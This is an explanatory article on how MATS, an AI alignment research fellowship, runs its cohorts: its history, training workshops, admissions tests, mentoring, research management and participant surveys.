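# How a MATS cohort runs: training, research and extension phases

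## What MATS is and how a cohort moves through its phases

MATS, short for ML (machine learning) Alignment and Theory Scholars, is a fellowship for people who want to enter AI alignment research or the related fields of AI security and AI governance. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and how to notice and limit the damage when they do not. The fellowship pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher, called a mentor, for two to three months of full-time research, mainly in Berkeley, California, and in London. The nonprofit that runs the fellowship is also called MATS.

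Fellows start together in a cohort, which MATS names after its season and year. Each cohort is divided into streams. A stream is one mentor, or several with a shared research agenda, and the fellows who work with them. A cohort can pass through three phases. In the training phase, fellows prepare, usually online, before they travel. Some mentors also use this phase to decide which fellows to keep. The research phase is the core of the fellowship and consists of 8 to 12 weeks of full-time work on a project. Fellows can then apply for an extension phase, and those MATS accepts continue for some months with less supervision.

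### From a six-week trial to three cohorts a year

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the first version of MATS as a six-week trial in late 2021, with one researcher, Evan Hubinger, doing all the mentoring. As a final exercise, each participant wrote an explanation and expansion of an existing piece of alignment research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish. The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors by MATS's later count. The following winter's cohort, which SERI organised jointly with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), had 58 fellows and 17 mentors. A grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, paid the stipends because SERI could not fund fellows itself.

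The project then loosened its ties to Stanford. By October 2023 it was recruiting as MATS rather than SERI MATS. BERI remained its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers a project's money, until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page. MATS is now an independent public charity in the United States with a subsidiary company in Britain, and Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith lead it as co-executive directors. The cash donations listed on the *Financial Transparency* page add up to about $6.2 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Roughly three quarters of the 2025 money came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving.

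The cohorts grew too. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026, more than ever before. Autumn 2026 was its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year. When recruiting for Winter 2027, MATS counted 631 alumni. The subject matter has also widened. In 2021, SERI aimed to get more people working on alignment theory. Applicants for Autumn 2026 chose among seven tracks, or broad research areas, including "Theory" and two new ones, "Biosecurity" and "Founding and Field-Building".

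### The reasoning behind the structure

When SERI announced the Summer 2022 cohort, it explained why it had designed the fellowship as it did, and much of what MATS does today still follows from that reasoning. SERI said that mentors' time limited the whole program. A weak fellow takes up hours that a strong one could have had, so the organisers preferred to be too strict in admissions: "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." Each mentor supplied selection questions and accepted only people they would be happy to supervise. Mentors could also leave the program whenever they wanted.

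SERI used those scarce hours for one-to-one supervision because it believed that working with a mentor is the best and quickest way to learn alignment research, and that a reading curriculum alone works less well for many people. It offered no data for this. It also expected some fellows to help their mentors as research assistants, which would make up for part of the time mentors put in. For the first few months, it generally preferred fellows to work on their mentor's agenda instead of their own.

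SERI believed that many people could do this work and that the obstacles they faced were mundane. They might have nobody in the field to mentor them, no peers to discuss research with, little financial stability or a low tolerance for risk. An organisation can supply contacts, company and money far more easily than talent, so SERI offered grants, shared housing and shared offices. It also regarded alignment as a field without a settled paradigm, and therefore wanted fellows spread across many research agendas so that one mistaken assumption would not undermine all their work.

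Later cohorts provide some evidence on these beliefs, most of it from MATS's own surveys. Rocket, Vaughan and other MATS staff reviewed the Winter 2023–24 cohort and found that 95% of mentors would have had to take time from their own projects to mentor another fellow. That fits the claim about mentors' time. But money was also a limit in Summer 2023 and again that winter, when MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors would have taken. Its executives rationed the places, judging, for instance, whether a new mentor's first fellow was worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

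Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS had not existed. About 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. The first group closely matches the people SERI described, who were already willing to do the work but lacked someone to guide it. But these answers are guesses by people MATS had admitted, and they are little help in estimating how many able people never applied. MATS has found it harder to spread its research across agendas. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, featured in 52% of the cohort's closing presentations, and the staff decided to change the balance.

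### How mentors shape admissions and the working week

MATS first chooses mentors, who then choose fellows. When choosing mentors, its executives consider how much a mentor's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk from AI and what trusted experts think of it. They also consider what the mentor would do without MATS, since a researcher with a steady supply of doctoral students may gain little from the fellowship. Rocket and colleagues report that 15% of the 429 applicants for Winter 2023–24 reached the research phase, with rates for individual mentors ranging from 2.6% to 33%. In Summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because they found no applicant who met the required standard.

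MATS's staff give a second reason for this severity, besides mentors' time. They expect a few fellows to account for most of the good that a cohort does, so they think it is worth carefully distinguishing among the strongest applicants, even if a hard application discourages some promising people. This strictness is in some tension with the optimism of 2022. SERI's ideal applicant already knew the field about as well as someone who had finished an introductory course, and had done technical research before. People without contacts or peers in the field are probably less likely to arrive with that knowledge. More recently, MATS has moved part of the selection away from mentors. Its staff assess applicants centrally before mentors see them, and a matching process then combines mentors' and applicants' rankings.

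Once the research phase begins, a fellow's week depends largely on their stream, and the streams MATS advertised for Autumn 2026 vary widely. In the stream run by the AI company Anthropic, researchers pitch projects at an opening session, and fellows try some out for about a week before starting work on an assigned project in the second week. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, work in its offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers there or learning about their work. One biosecurity mentor offered two half-hour meetings a week and wide freedom in choosing a project, but no help with debugging code. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, though two other biosecurity streams listed a single weekly meeting of 30 to 60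 minutes as the default.

A mentor can also keep a separate schedule. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, tries out many more people than he eventually supervises. In *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, Ha (2025) of MATS announced that about 32 candidates would begin a five-week online phase four months before the rest of the cohort started work, and that about 8 of them would go on to the research phase.

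### Summer 2023, from application to extension

The Summer 2023 cohort went through all three phases. MATS admitted 69 of 461 applicants (15%) to a training phase that ran from June 5 to June 30. Some mentors had arranged in advance to select again at the end of training, and 60 fellows continued to the research phase, which ran from July 10 to September 1 under 15 mentors. Fifty of them worked in person and ten remotely. Of the fellows, 37% had a bachelor's degree or less, while 23% had a doctorate or were studying for one. Halfway through the research phase, each fellow had to submit a research plan, and the phase ended with a day of ten-minute talks.

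Thirty-three fellows then applied for the extension, and MATS accepted 25, or 76%. The extension ran from September 18 to January 1. Sixteen of the 25 moved to an office in London, two stayed in Berkeley and seven worked remotely.

The largest cut came before training started, when 392 people dropped out of consideration. Nine more left between training and research, and eight asked for an extension but didn't get one. This is roughly what one would expect from an organisation trying to save mentors' time, because reading an application takes a mentor much less time than supervising a fellow for two months. Even so, MATS's staff later concluded that the first cut had been too lenient. They thought that some fellows in the research phase were unlikely to go on to work that justified the time spent mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified those people.

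In Summer 2023, a fellow who stayed to the end spent four weeks in training, eight in research and about fifteen in the extension. Sixty fellows did the research phase and 25 continued into the extension, which gives 480 fellow-weeks of research and about 375 of extension. The extension therefore made up about 44% of the two combined. In January 2026, MATS put that share at about 60%, with approximately 75% of fellows continuing into the extension.

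### The calendar of each cohort

The table below gives the dates for seven cohorts. Several of these dates come only from announcements, and the last column marks them as plans. The Summer 2022 plan included a research sprint, a short, intense project that tests how well someone does research.

| Cohort | Training phase | Research phase | Extension phase | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | June 6 – July 1, then a research sprint July 4 – 15 | July 25 – September 16 | No dates; further funding at mentors' discretion | Planned (SERI) |
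| Winter 2022–23 | November 7 – mid-December | January 3 – February 24 | Possible two months from February 24 | Planned (SERI) |
| Summer 2023 | June 5 – 30 | July 10 – September 1 | September 18 – January 1 | Reported |
| Winter 2023–24 | November 20 – December 22, Nanda's stream only | January 8 – March 15 | April 1 – July 19 | Reported (Rocket and colleagues) |
| Summer 2026 | February 2 – March 6, Nanda's stream only | June 1 – August 21 | 6 to 12 months, from about two weeks after the research phase | Planned (Ha; MATS) |
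| Autumn 2026 | None announced for the whole cohort | September 28 – December 4 | 6 to 12 months, from December | Planned (MATS) |
| Winter 2027 | None announced for the whole cohort | January 19 – April 10, 2027 | 6 to 12 months | Planned (MATS) |

For Summer 2022, SERI planned four weeks of part-time online study followed by the two-week sprint, but MATS later reported five weeks online. Both accounts give eight weeks for the research phase in Berkeley. SERI's announcement for the following winter gives two end dates for training, December 14 and December 16.

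Winter 2023–24 is the only cohort for which both a full plan and a later report exist. In October 2023, MATS planned to train most of the cohort from January 8 to 21 and start research on January 22. It then dropped the common training phase, partly for lack of time and partly because of fellows' feedback. Research therefore began on January 8 and lasted ten weeks instead of the planned eight.

The later calendars continue this trend. The announced dates no longer include preparation for the whole cohort, the research phase has grown to 10 or 12 weeks, and the optional extension has grown from two months in early 2023 to between six and twelve months. With three cohorts a year, the phases of different cohorts now overlap. A Summer 2026 fellow with a twelve-month extension would still be working when the Autumn 2026 and Winter 2027 cohorts arrived, and when the Summer 2027 cohort, which MATS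 plans to start on June 1, began.

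## Training before the research phase, from John Wentworth's workshops to today's admissions tests

For the final exercise of the 2021 trial, each participant signed up to explain and expand one of the posts Evan Hubinger had chosen. SERI planned to publish the 10 to 15 results on the Alignment Forum and the related discussion site LessWrong over about ten days in December. A newcomer can do this exercise without first finding an original research question, and anyone who knows the original post can check the result.

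### John Wentworth's teams of three

John Wentworth, a mentor who works on agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems have in common), tried something more ambitious with the Summer 2022 cohort. He used his three weeks of training to test his ideas about how people become strong researchers. *MATS Models* (2022) describes these ideas. He put his fellows into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator" (a blend of "distiller" and "facilitator"). The distillitator helps the others put half-formed ideas into words and writes up the team's work for outsiders.

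Wentworth uses an argument about information to explain why he pairs a theorist with an experimentalist. Very few of the vast number of possible theories about anything complicated are true or useful. One bit of information answers one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so each bit halves the number of candidates. A researcher facing 2ⁿ equally likely theories therefore needs n bits to find the right one. Experiments supply many bits, but the world has so many variables that someone experimenting blindly would need exponentially many experiments, so theory has to narrow down what to look at. Wentworth's example is the transistor, whose history he takes from the writer Jason Crawford. Researchers noticed odd behaviour in semiconductors, devised a theory to explain it and used the theory to build a device. When the device did not work quite as predicted, they returned to the theory.

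The distillitator's job comes from a claim that Wentworth attributes to fellow alignment researcher Nate Soares, though he had not checked his wording with Soares. In this account, the hard step in theoretical work is turning a vague intuition into a rigorous derivation, and at most two people can take part in it. One has the idea, and the other asks for examples, restates the argument and summarises it, but does not suggest solutions or steer, because a listener can easily replace a vague idea with a different one. Eli Tyre, who coined the name, had in mind someone who both explains research and helps people work through disagreements. Wentworth thinks these tasks need the same skill, keeping one's own mental picture matched to someone else's.

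Wentworth limited teams to three people because he thinks that is the most who can actively work on the same thing together. In his view, a fourth usually adds nothing, and a group of five starts to split into subgroups. He also finds it hard to recruit anyone who is strong in even two of theory, experiment and writing. Each member had a role, but everyone was supposed to do some of everything. The role made them responsible for a task when nobody else was doing it.

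Wentworth did not compare these teams with fellows working alone or in pairs, so his case for them rests on argument. He also thinks that experimentalists are the easiest to recruit, because a CV with machine learning experience is a decent guide, and that writing samples reveal a good distillitator. He considers theoretical skill the hardest to recognise, especially in people who explain themselves badly, as he thinks most aspiring theorists do.

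### From a party to a conjecture

All of Wentworth's exercises train people to keep track of an extra piece of information while they do something else. In the simplest, a fellow reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field, stopping after each sentence to sketch a concrete example of what it might mean, guessing where necessary. A partner complains that the example is too vague. The pair then do the same with an abstract argument that one of them explains aloud. Wentworth found that almost nobody complains enough, so he told partners to overdo it.

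The conjecture workshop applies this habit to original ideas. One person starts with an intuitive argument and tries to turn it into a mathematical conjecture, while the other facilitates. Wentworth's example begins with a story about someone planning a small party, who wants ten people in one room on a particular night. If each person has k options for that night, there are k¹⁰ combinations, and the host wants one of them. The next step is to make the concrete claim that the host's actions have to "point in the same direction". For instance, all ten calendar invitations must give the same time and place. During these two steps, the facilitator keeps asking what each abstract phrase refers to physically.

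The third step is a general claim that, to steer part of the world into a small set of possible states, a system must take actions that consistently point the same way. The facilitator has the partner repeat this slowly several times, names each important thing in it, and asks what kind of mathematical object each one is. The formal statement that follows uses a probability distribution, P′, over states of the world in which the party succeeds. For a state X, log P′(X) is high if X is typical of those worlds. The conjecture is that many of the host's actions must lead to outcomes in a high percentile, still to be chosen, for the expected value of log P′(X). If any part is vague, the pair go back to the story.

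Finally they "wiggle" the example by asking what can vary in the story and whether the same things can vary in the mathematics. Moving the party to another night, for instance, changes nothing essential if all ten invitations change together. A formula that worked for only one date would be too narrow, and one that allowed ten separate dates would miss the fact that the invitations share a date. The facilitator asks these questions but leaves the partner to answer them.

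### Experiments and the game tree

A test that only confirms or refutes a hypothesis yields at most one bit of information, so Wentworth asked fellows to design quick ways of looking at a system that might also reveal things they had not thought to ask about. His example was computing the largest singular values of a matrix inside a neural network, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If one value is far larger than the others, almost all the information is passing through a single direction. The same calculation can answer other questions and expose unexpected patterns. But the exercise relied heavily on Wentworth to tell groups whether their designs met this standard, and he thought it needed more work before others could use it. Fellows got more reliable feedback from another exercise, in which they estimated how long each part of a program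 would take to run and then ran it.

The largest exercise was the "game tree of alignment". Fellows listed strategies for making AI safe, then how each would fail, how someone might patch the failure, how the patch would fail, and so on. When the tree became too big, they looked for obstacles that recurred on many branches. Wentworth used the exercise because he thought most newcomers waste years on dead ends or minor subproblems, and that the recurring obstacles show where to work instead. He noted that he and two other researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had reached essentially the same subproblem by very different routes. That subproblem, ontology identification, is how to find the things people care about within an AI's model of the world. Christiano reached it within months of adopting a similar method of proposing and breaking strategies, after years on other approaches.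 This is weak evidence for the exercise, because it comes from the careers of only three people, one of whom is Wentworth himself.

About 15 people built the tree as one giant nested list in a shared document. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He suggested assigning some people to attack the strategies, or using sticky notes on a wall.

People told Wentworth they benefited a lot from doing each workshop once, but he did not know how often they should repeat them or whether the skills lasted at all. He thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. Much of the extra time would go to technical study, and the rest to practice on famous hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture and fast integer factorisation. The aim was to solve the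 problem outright, because trying to do so forces a person to look for deep insight when standard methods fail.

### A common course and what replaced it

Wentworth's workshops suited one mentor's idea of research. MATS also wanted every fellow to know enough about the field to follow other fellows' projects and visiting speakers' talks, so it used Alignment 201, a course from the education project AI Safety Fundamentals. In Summer 2023, fellows were supposed to complete it in four discussion sessions with a teaching assistant, but about 25% attended none and only about 15% attended all four. The average rating was 6.8 out of 10.

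MATS staff thought attendance was poor mainly because many mentors assigned reading on their own subjects. Some told fellows to give Alignment 201 a low priority. This was reasonable, since each mentor would soon be supervising a project in one area and gained more from a fellow who knew that area well. The course also had to serve people with very different backgrounds. One fellow found the discussions too elementary, while another wanted a slower pace. Several said that much of the value came from their facilitator's knowledge and experience.

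In Winter 2023–24, MATS replaced the Alignment 201 course with seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, held during the research phase. Staff reasoned that the course had been designed for remote participants with limited time and little help from facilitators, and that MATS no longer had to accept those limits. MATS wrote its own curriculum around disagreements that affected fellows' research, and enrolled everyone who did not opt out.

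Attendance probably improved, with the median fellow going to four of the seven discussions. But 51% of fellows said they would have preferred fewer, and nearly 6% many fewer. After the move, the discussions competed with a project that had a ten-week deadline instead of a mentor's reading list. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in for the next cohort and to hold more of them early. One fellow said the discussions also brought together people who would not otherwise have met, because MATS assigned the groups at random.

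### Neel Nanda's research sprint

Neel Nanda kept a training phase because he used it to decide whom to supervise. His applicants for Winter 2023–24 spent about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. He admitted 30 people. For three weeks they watched him do research live, heard lectures, read papers in groups, wrote code in pairs and debated whether the field was useful. Each pair then spent two weeks on a research sprint, and Nanda chose whom to keep based mainly on the results. Ten people continued, and the successful pairs carried their sprint projects into the research phase.

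Another 14 people took part knowing they had no chance of continuing. MATS's staff took this as a sign that the training was worth having even without a place at the end. Their participation shows demand for the teaching, but as far as MATS knew, none of the 14 did the sprint, which was the most demanding part and decided who stayed.

Nanda has kept the same basic design. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked applicants for the cohort that started work in January 2026 to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up of what they had learned. The paid online "exploration phase" that followed was as long as the one in his Summer 2026 round and had the same number of places. The first three weeks were part-time and largely unstructured, with talks, reading and several short projects that participants organised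 themselves. The last two were a full-time sprint in pairs. About one in four participants would continue, compared with one in three in Winter 2023–24.

Nanda argues that this effort lets him find the best people and not just those with impressive credentials. Of the eight fellows he took in Summer 2025, five had little earlier experience of mechanistic interpretability. Of those he turned away that summer, five found other MATS mentors, and he helped between eight and ten write papers based on their sprints. He reports that the typical participant rates the five weeks as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. He also warns that some find the competition very stressful, and that people with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, is a former fellow of Nanda's who now works for him at Google DeepMind. He said in MATS's stream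 descriptions for 2026 that he would interview sprint participants whom Nanda could not take.

Nanda encourages applicants to use AI models for both code and writing, because he wants to see how well they would do research with the tools they would normally use. But MATS forbids applicants to write any part of its general application with a language model unless a particular test or form allows it, and may disqualify anyone who breaks this rule.

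### Admission to the Winter 2027 cohort

Everyone else goes through MATS's central assessment. For Winter 2027, MATS says applicants first submitted their background, two long answers of roughly 200 to 600 words and sometimes answers to a few track-specific questions. They also took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which MATS said required no specialised preparation. This stage closed on September 6, 2026. The reasoning test may help people whom MATS says other routes into the field overlook. In its announcement for the cohort, MATS invited applications from technical researchers with no machine learning experience, provided they could show strong reasoning and research potential.

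In the second stage, applicants to the Empirical track took one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste, which is the ability to choose good problems and judge which direction is worth pursuing. The coding assessment took three to five hours. Those who passed then applied to individual streams and ranked them, while applicants to the other tracks went straight to choosing streams. Mentors reviewed the applications from October to early November, often adding their own interviews or work tests, and ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS then matched the two sets of rankings and made offers by mid-November, about two months before the research phase.

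There is some evidence on how well such a process works, from Summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally. About 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Language models graded much of the material. For the Empirical track they produced a combined score:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

A multiplier cut the research score to 85% or 60% of its value for applicants whose experience was further from the streams they wanted. Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, so its direct weight in the total was only 7%. That weighting may suit experimental work, but a formula like this would be poor at finding the theorists Wentworth thought hard to recognise.

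The research-taste test asked applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants to empirical streams took it. In a random pair of test-takers, one later ranked by a mentor and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher test score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The combined score did about as well, at 62%, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated, so each probably measures something the other doesn't. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top band and 12% of those in the bottom one. But streams chose whether to use the test, and mentors who saw the results may have acted on them, which would make the test look more predictive than it is.

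Coding tests have a longer but less encouraging record. MATS first bought them from a company called CodeSignal for Winter 2023–24, to save mentors the work of checking programming skill. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of several cohorts, found that CodeSignal scores predicted who got in but had practically no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. This may be partly because most people who got in had scored well, so their scores varied little. The analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. It also found that everything in an application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, so mentors still learn a great deal about fellows only after the work begins.

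MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 66 of the 108 people who accepted offers for Summer 2026 (61%) joined one of their top three streams, including 40 (37%) who joined their first choice. Another 18 joined a stream they hadn't listed, often because they had submitted no list.

These tests may have replaced the selection that some mentors once did through training. MATS introduced coding tests in the same cohort in which it dropped the common training phase, just after its staff had decided that they needed to filter applicants better. But this connection is an inference. Neither of the reasons MATS gave for dropping the training concerned selection, and Alignment 201 was never used to select people. The nine fellows who left after training in Summer 2023 came mostly from two streams, whose mentors had judged them mainly on a research sprint.

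A few hours of tests can also favor different applicants than two weeks of research would. In Summer 2026, 23 people from Nanda's training also entered the central process, and 14 of them failed its second stage. Mentors still ranked 8 of those 14, almost the same proportion as among the 9 who passed. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* suggests that Nanda's separate process may account for those rankings. If so, he wanted several people the central score would have rejected, after watching them do research for five weeks.

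## The research phase and the support fellows receive

Most fellows arrive with a mentor but without a settled project. In a guide for prospective Summer 2026 fellows, MATS (2026) explained that fellows usually spend the early weeks refining or rethinking an idea and learning how their mentor likes to work. They also have to learn what good progress looks like on a question with no known answer. They normally work 40 hours a week, with a research plan due about halfway through and a public symposium at the end.

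### Choosing a project

Mentors differ in how much freedom they give fellows to choose a topic. In Summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows reported total creative control. Another quarter picked from a list or worked on whatever their mentor assigned, and the rest were in between. About half said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the work, while the others' mentors discussed the details of carrying it out. Some mentors care more about developing fellows' judgement than about a finished paper, and encourage them to change direction often.

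Fellows in the Anthropic stream, which MATS called the "megastream" in Summer 2026, choose from projects pitched by dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations. They can also pitch their own. Fellows submit their preferences after the trial week. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at its milestones, and other researchers can join as co-mentors. Fellows meet their mentors weekly, and some teams also hold short daily meetings among themselves.

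Fellows at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) work in ARC's offices on its single research agenda. ARC pairs each fellow with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests, and the two agree on a project that serves ARC's goals. They often meet for two or three hours a week. Most fellows work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. They can therefore change projects easily, but not agendas. Megastream fellows have about a week to choose from many agendas. That week is a twelfth of the summer research phase, but it seems worthwhile if it keeps a fellow from spending the other eleven on an idea that doesn't work.

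Many fellows get more than the one hour a week that MATS tells them to expect. Rocket and colleagues found that the median fellow in Winter 2023–24 communicated with their mentor for two hours a week, and the average was three. Fellows rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. Half of the rest chose their peers. Most complaints were that mentors were too distant. One remote fellow said that weekly meetings near the end lasted 20 to 30 minutes and were mostly progress updates.

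### The research plan and the symposium

A research plan has to describe a risk from AI, explain how the fellow's work could reduce it (a "theory of change"), and set out a specific project with deadlines. MATS wants fellows to practise thinking about why their research matters, and to have text they can reuse in grant applications. In Winter 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. At the start of that research phase, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. MATS attributes much of this change to the plan and related workshops.

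Some fellows neglect the plan. In Summer 2023, these included fellows who already had funding or did not want an extension, and some mentors told their fellows to put research first. The Alignment 201 course had also competed with research a few weeks earlier. The unsigned MATS analysis of several cohorts found that plan scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings of fellows, and that the correlation had weakened over time. Either the plan measures a skill that mentors pay little attention to, or it measures research ability badly.

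The symposium has changed as cohorts have grown. In Winter 2023–24, MATS extended it from one day to two so that nobody had to choose between talks in different rooms. Each fellow gave a talk, and an average of 15 audience members graded each one. This would be hard to do with a much larger cohort, and MATS has since moved to posters. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports that the Summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and that MATS invited ten teams to give talks.

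At the Winter 2026 symposium, all 87 fellows contributed to posters, and several teams gave talks based on their research plans. MATS (2026) sorted the 54 posters into six categories, with 17 under interpretability and 13 under oversight and control, which covers ways to supervise AI systems and contain those that misbehave. Interpretability accounted for 31% of posters, compared with 52% of talks two years earlier. MATS wanted this share to fall, though the real decline is probably smaller because the earlier figure includes every talk that featured the subject. The projects varied widely. One team's AI agent entered more than 30 real hacking competitions and reached the top 40 in the world rankings. Another team studied American public opinion and identified five groups with different worries about AI.

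### From optional coaching to research management

In Summer 2023, five MATS coaches offered fellows optional one-to-one sessions on planning, productivity, careers and conflicts with colleagues, a service MATS called Scholar Support. The coaches did not tell mentors what fellows said, because a mentor's opinion affects whether a fellow can continue, and fellows might otherwise hide their problems. Coaching also gave fellows time that mentors might not have, since 55% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or definitely refuse a request for more time.

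But the coaches did not normally talk to mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so a problem that affected a whole stream was hard to notice. That autumn, during the extension phase, a MATS coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic, tried giving each of Perez's fellows a compulsory weekly check-in with a member of staff. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing it needed and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez, and summarised the answers in a weekly report. Perez said these notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins". In Winter 2023–24, MATS made this service, called research management, its main form of one-to-one support.

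MATS surveyed people about both services and asked how large a grant they would have valued as much as the meetings.

| Survey question | Coaching: fellows, Summer 2023 | Research management: fellows, Winter 2023–24 | Research management: mentors, Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it, average | 7.9/10 | 7.9/10 | 7.7/10 |
| Equivalent grant, average | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
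| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Productive hours gained, average | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |

The average value of coaching is misleading because one fellow answered $40,000, which they confirmed was not a typo. The totals for the question about hours imply about 30 respondents. If as many answered this question, that fellow alone raised the average by roughly $1,250. The medians better represent the typical fellow, who seems to have valued the two services about equally. The main gain from the change was that mentors now benefited too. Mentors gave higher dollar values than fellows, but only about 15 of them answered, and people with well-paid jobs may put a higher price on their time.

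Fellows gave up some privacy in exchange. MATS planned to share information with mentors only with the fellow's consent, but one mentor liked having a check on anything a fellow "doesn't say directly to me". Such a check is useful to a mentor, but the old confidentiality rule was meant to prevent it. Some fellows still confided in their research managers, and one said the greatest benefit was having someone they could safely talk to about dilemmas and confusions.

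A reader of the Winter 2023–24 review raised a different objection, arguing that as the research phase went on, managers should stop writing the reports and help fellows write their own. The reader considered keeping a supervisor informed one of the most important soft skills in research, and one that fellows would need when they no longer had a research manager. A MATS employee agreed that the skill mattered, but replied that fellows were extremely short of time during the ten weeks and had more time for research if they didn't write the reports. The employee suggested that they could learn the skill in a workshop near the end or practice it during the extension. A research manager who had worked with Perez added that they used to have fellows edit the reports before sending them. That seems a good compromise, since editing a page takes a few minutes and the fellow still learns what a mentor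 needs to know.

Research managers now meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. They have also taken on help with publications and much of what the coaches did, such as productivity coaching and career advice. But few alumni name staff support as the main thing MATS gave them. In a late-2025 survey of 123 alumni, which MATS analysed in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 13 named one-to-one support from staff, compared with 32 who named improved skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Alumni chose whether to respond, so the results probably overrepresent those doing well.

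### Seminars, workshops and community staff

MATS held 23 seminars with guest speakers in the eight weeks of Summer 2023. Average attendance was low, and staff decided they had scheduled too many. Staff also thought the crowded calendar made fellows miss important announcements. On at least one occasion, many fellows did not know about an imminent deadline. The following winter, MATS held 12 seminars over ten weeks.

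Fellows rated the in-person seminars of Summer 2023 0.9 points higher than the remote ones on a ten-point scale. There were 11 of each, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0088). But most in-person speakers lived nearby, and they may have been better speakers or had more relevant subjects. Fellows also chose which talks to attend and whether to rate them. MATS said it would prefer an in-person seminar if all else were equal, which is sensible, but we can't tell from these figures how much higher fellows would rate a remote speaker who travelled to Berkeley.

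The 12 winter seminars averaged 6.8 out of 10, where 10 meant that a talk had significantly changed the fellow's research interests or priorities. A third of the ratings came from people who found the talk better than expected, and 23% from people who found it worse. MATS also ran five workshops that winter, besides those on the research plan and symposium. They covered making research ideas concrete, theories of change, burnout, tools for working with language models, and preparing for a conference. Fellows organised other workshops themselves. MATS has since returned to a busier schedule. For the ten weeks of Summer 2025, MATS (2025) promised seminars and workshops two or three times a week, or 20 to 30 in all.

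Fellows can present their research informally in weekly lightning talks of about five minutes. MATS also arranges meals with researchers from other organisations, though these can go badly when fellows outnumber the researchers. A dinner with Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, scored about one point higher after MATS moved it from the MATS office to Constellation's. During the Winter 2023–24 research phase, the median fellow gained five professional contacts they could ask for advice and five potential collaborators, though remote fellows gained fewer.

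Community managers help with conflicts, stress and loneliness, and organise social events. MATS tries to keep this work separate from evaluation for the same reason that coaching was confidential. Most fellows rarely use the service. In Winter 2023–24, 67% met the community manager exactly once, and the median fellow gained no productive hours from the service. Fellows still gained 170 productive hours in total, mostly among a few people who needed a lot of help. Several others said they were glad to know someone was available.

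### Ratings and their limits

Fellows have consistently given MATS high scores. The Summer 2023 cohort rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.9 out of 10 on average, and the next cohort averaged 9.2. In January 2026, MATS reported an average of 9.4 and a median of 10 for its latest program, presumably Summer 2025. It gave no sample size, and the figures appeared in a passage about research management, so fellows may have been rating only that service rather than the whole fellowship.

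Readers of the Summer 2023 report criticised its use of such scales. Its summary emphasised that mentors had rated their enthusiasm for a fellow's research continuing at 7 or higher for 94% of fellows. One reader pointed out that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral, so the result might mean that 6% of fellows had failed rather than that 94% had succeeded. MATS replied that it had told mentors what the numbers meant, with 10 being "very disappointed" if the research stopped, 5 undecided and 1 fine with its stopping. It added that 28% of fellows had received a 9 and 18% a 10. The critics thought 46% at 9 or above was a good result, but one still felt that the summary was meant to oversell the program. The criticism had some merit, since the same report used the net promoter score, a common survey measure that counts 7 and 8 as neutral. However, one mentor said they had given 7s and 8s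 to fellows they were excited about, so treating those scores as neutral would be unfair to some fellows.

More recent ratings by mentors are lower and stable, averaging between 7.2 and 7.5 in each of the four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026, according to the unsigned analysis. Mentors rated each fellow on four qualities, but a single factor explained 60 to 70% of the variation, which suggests that a mentor's overall impression influenced all four ratings. This makes the ratings a poor guide to a fellow's particular skills.

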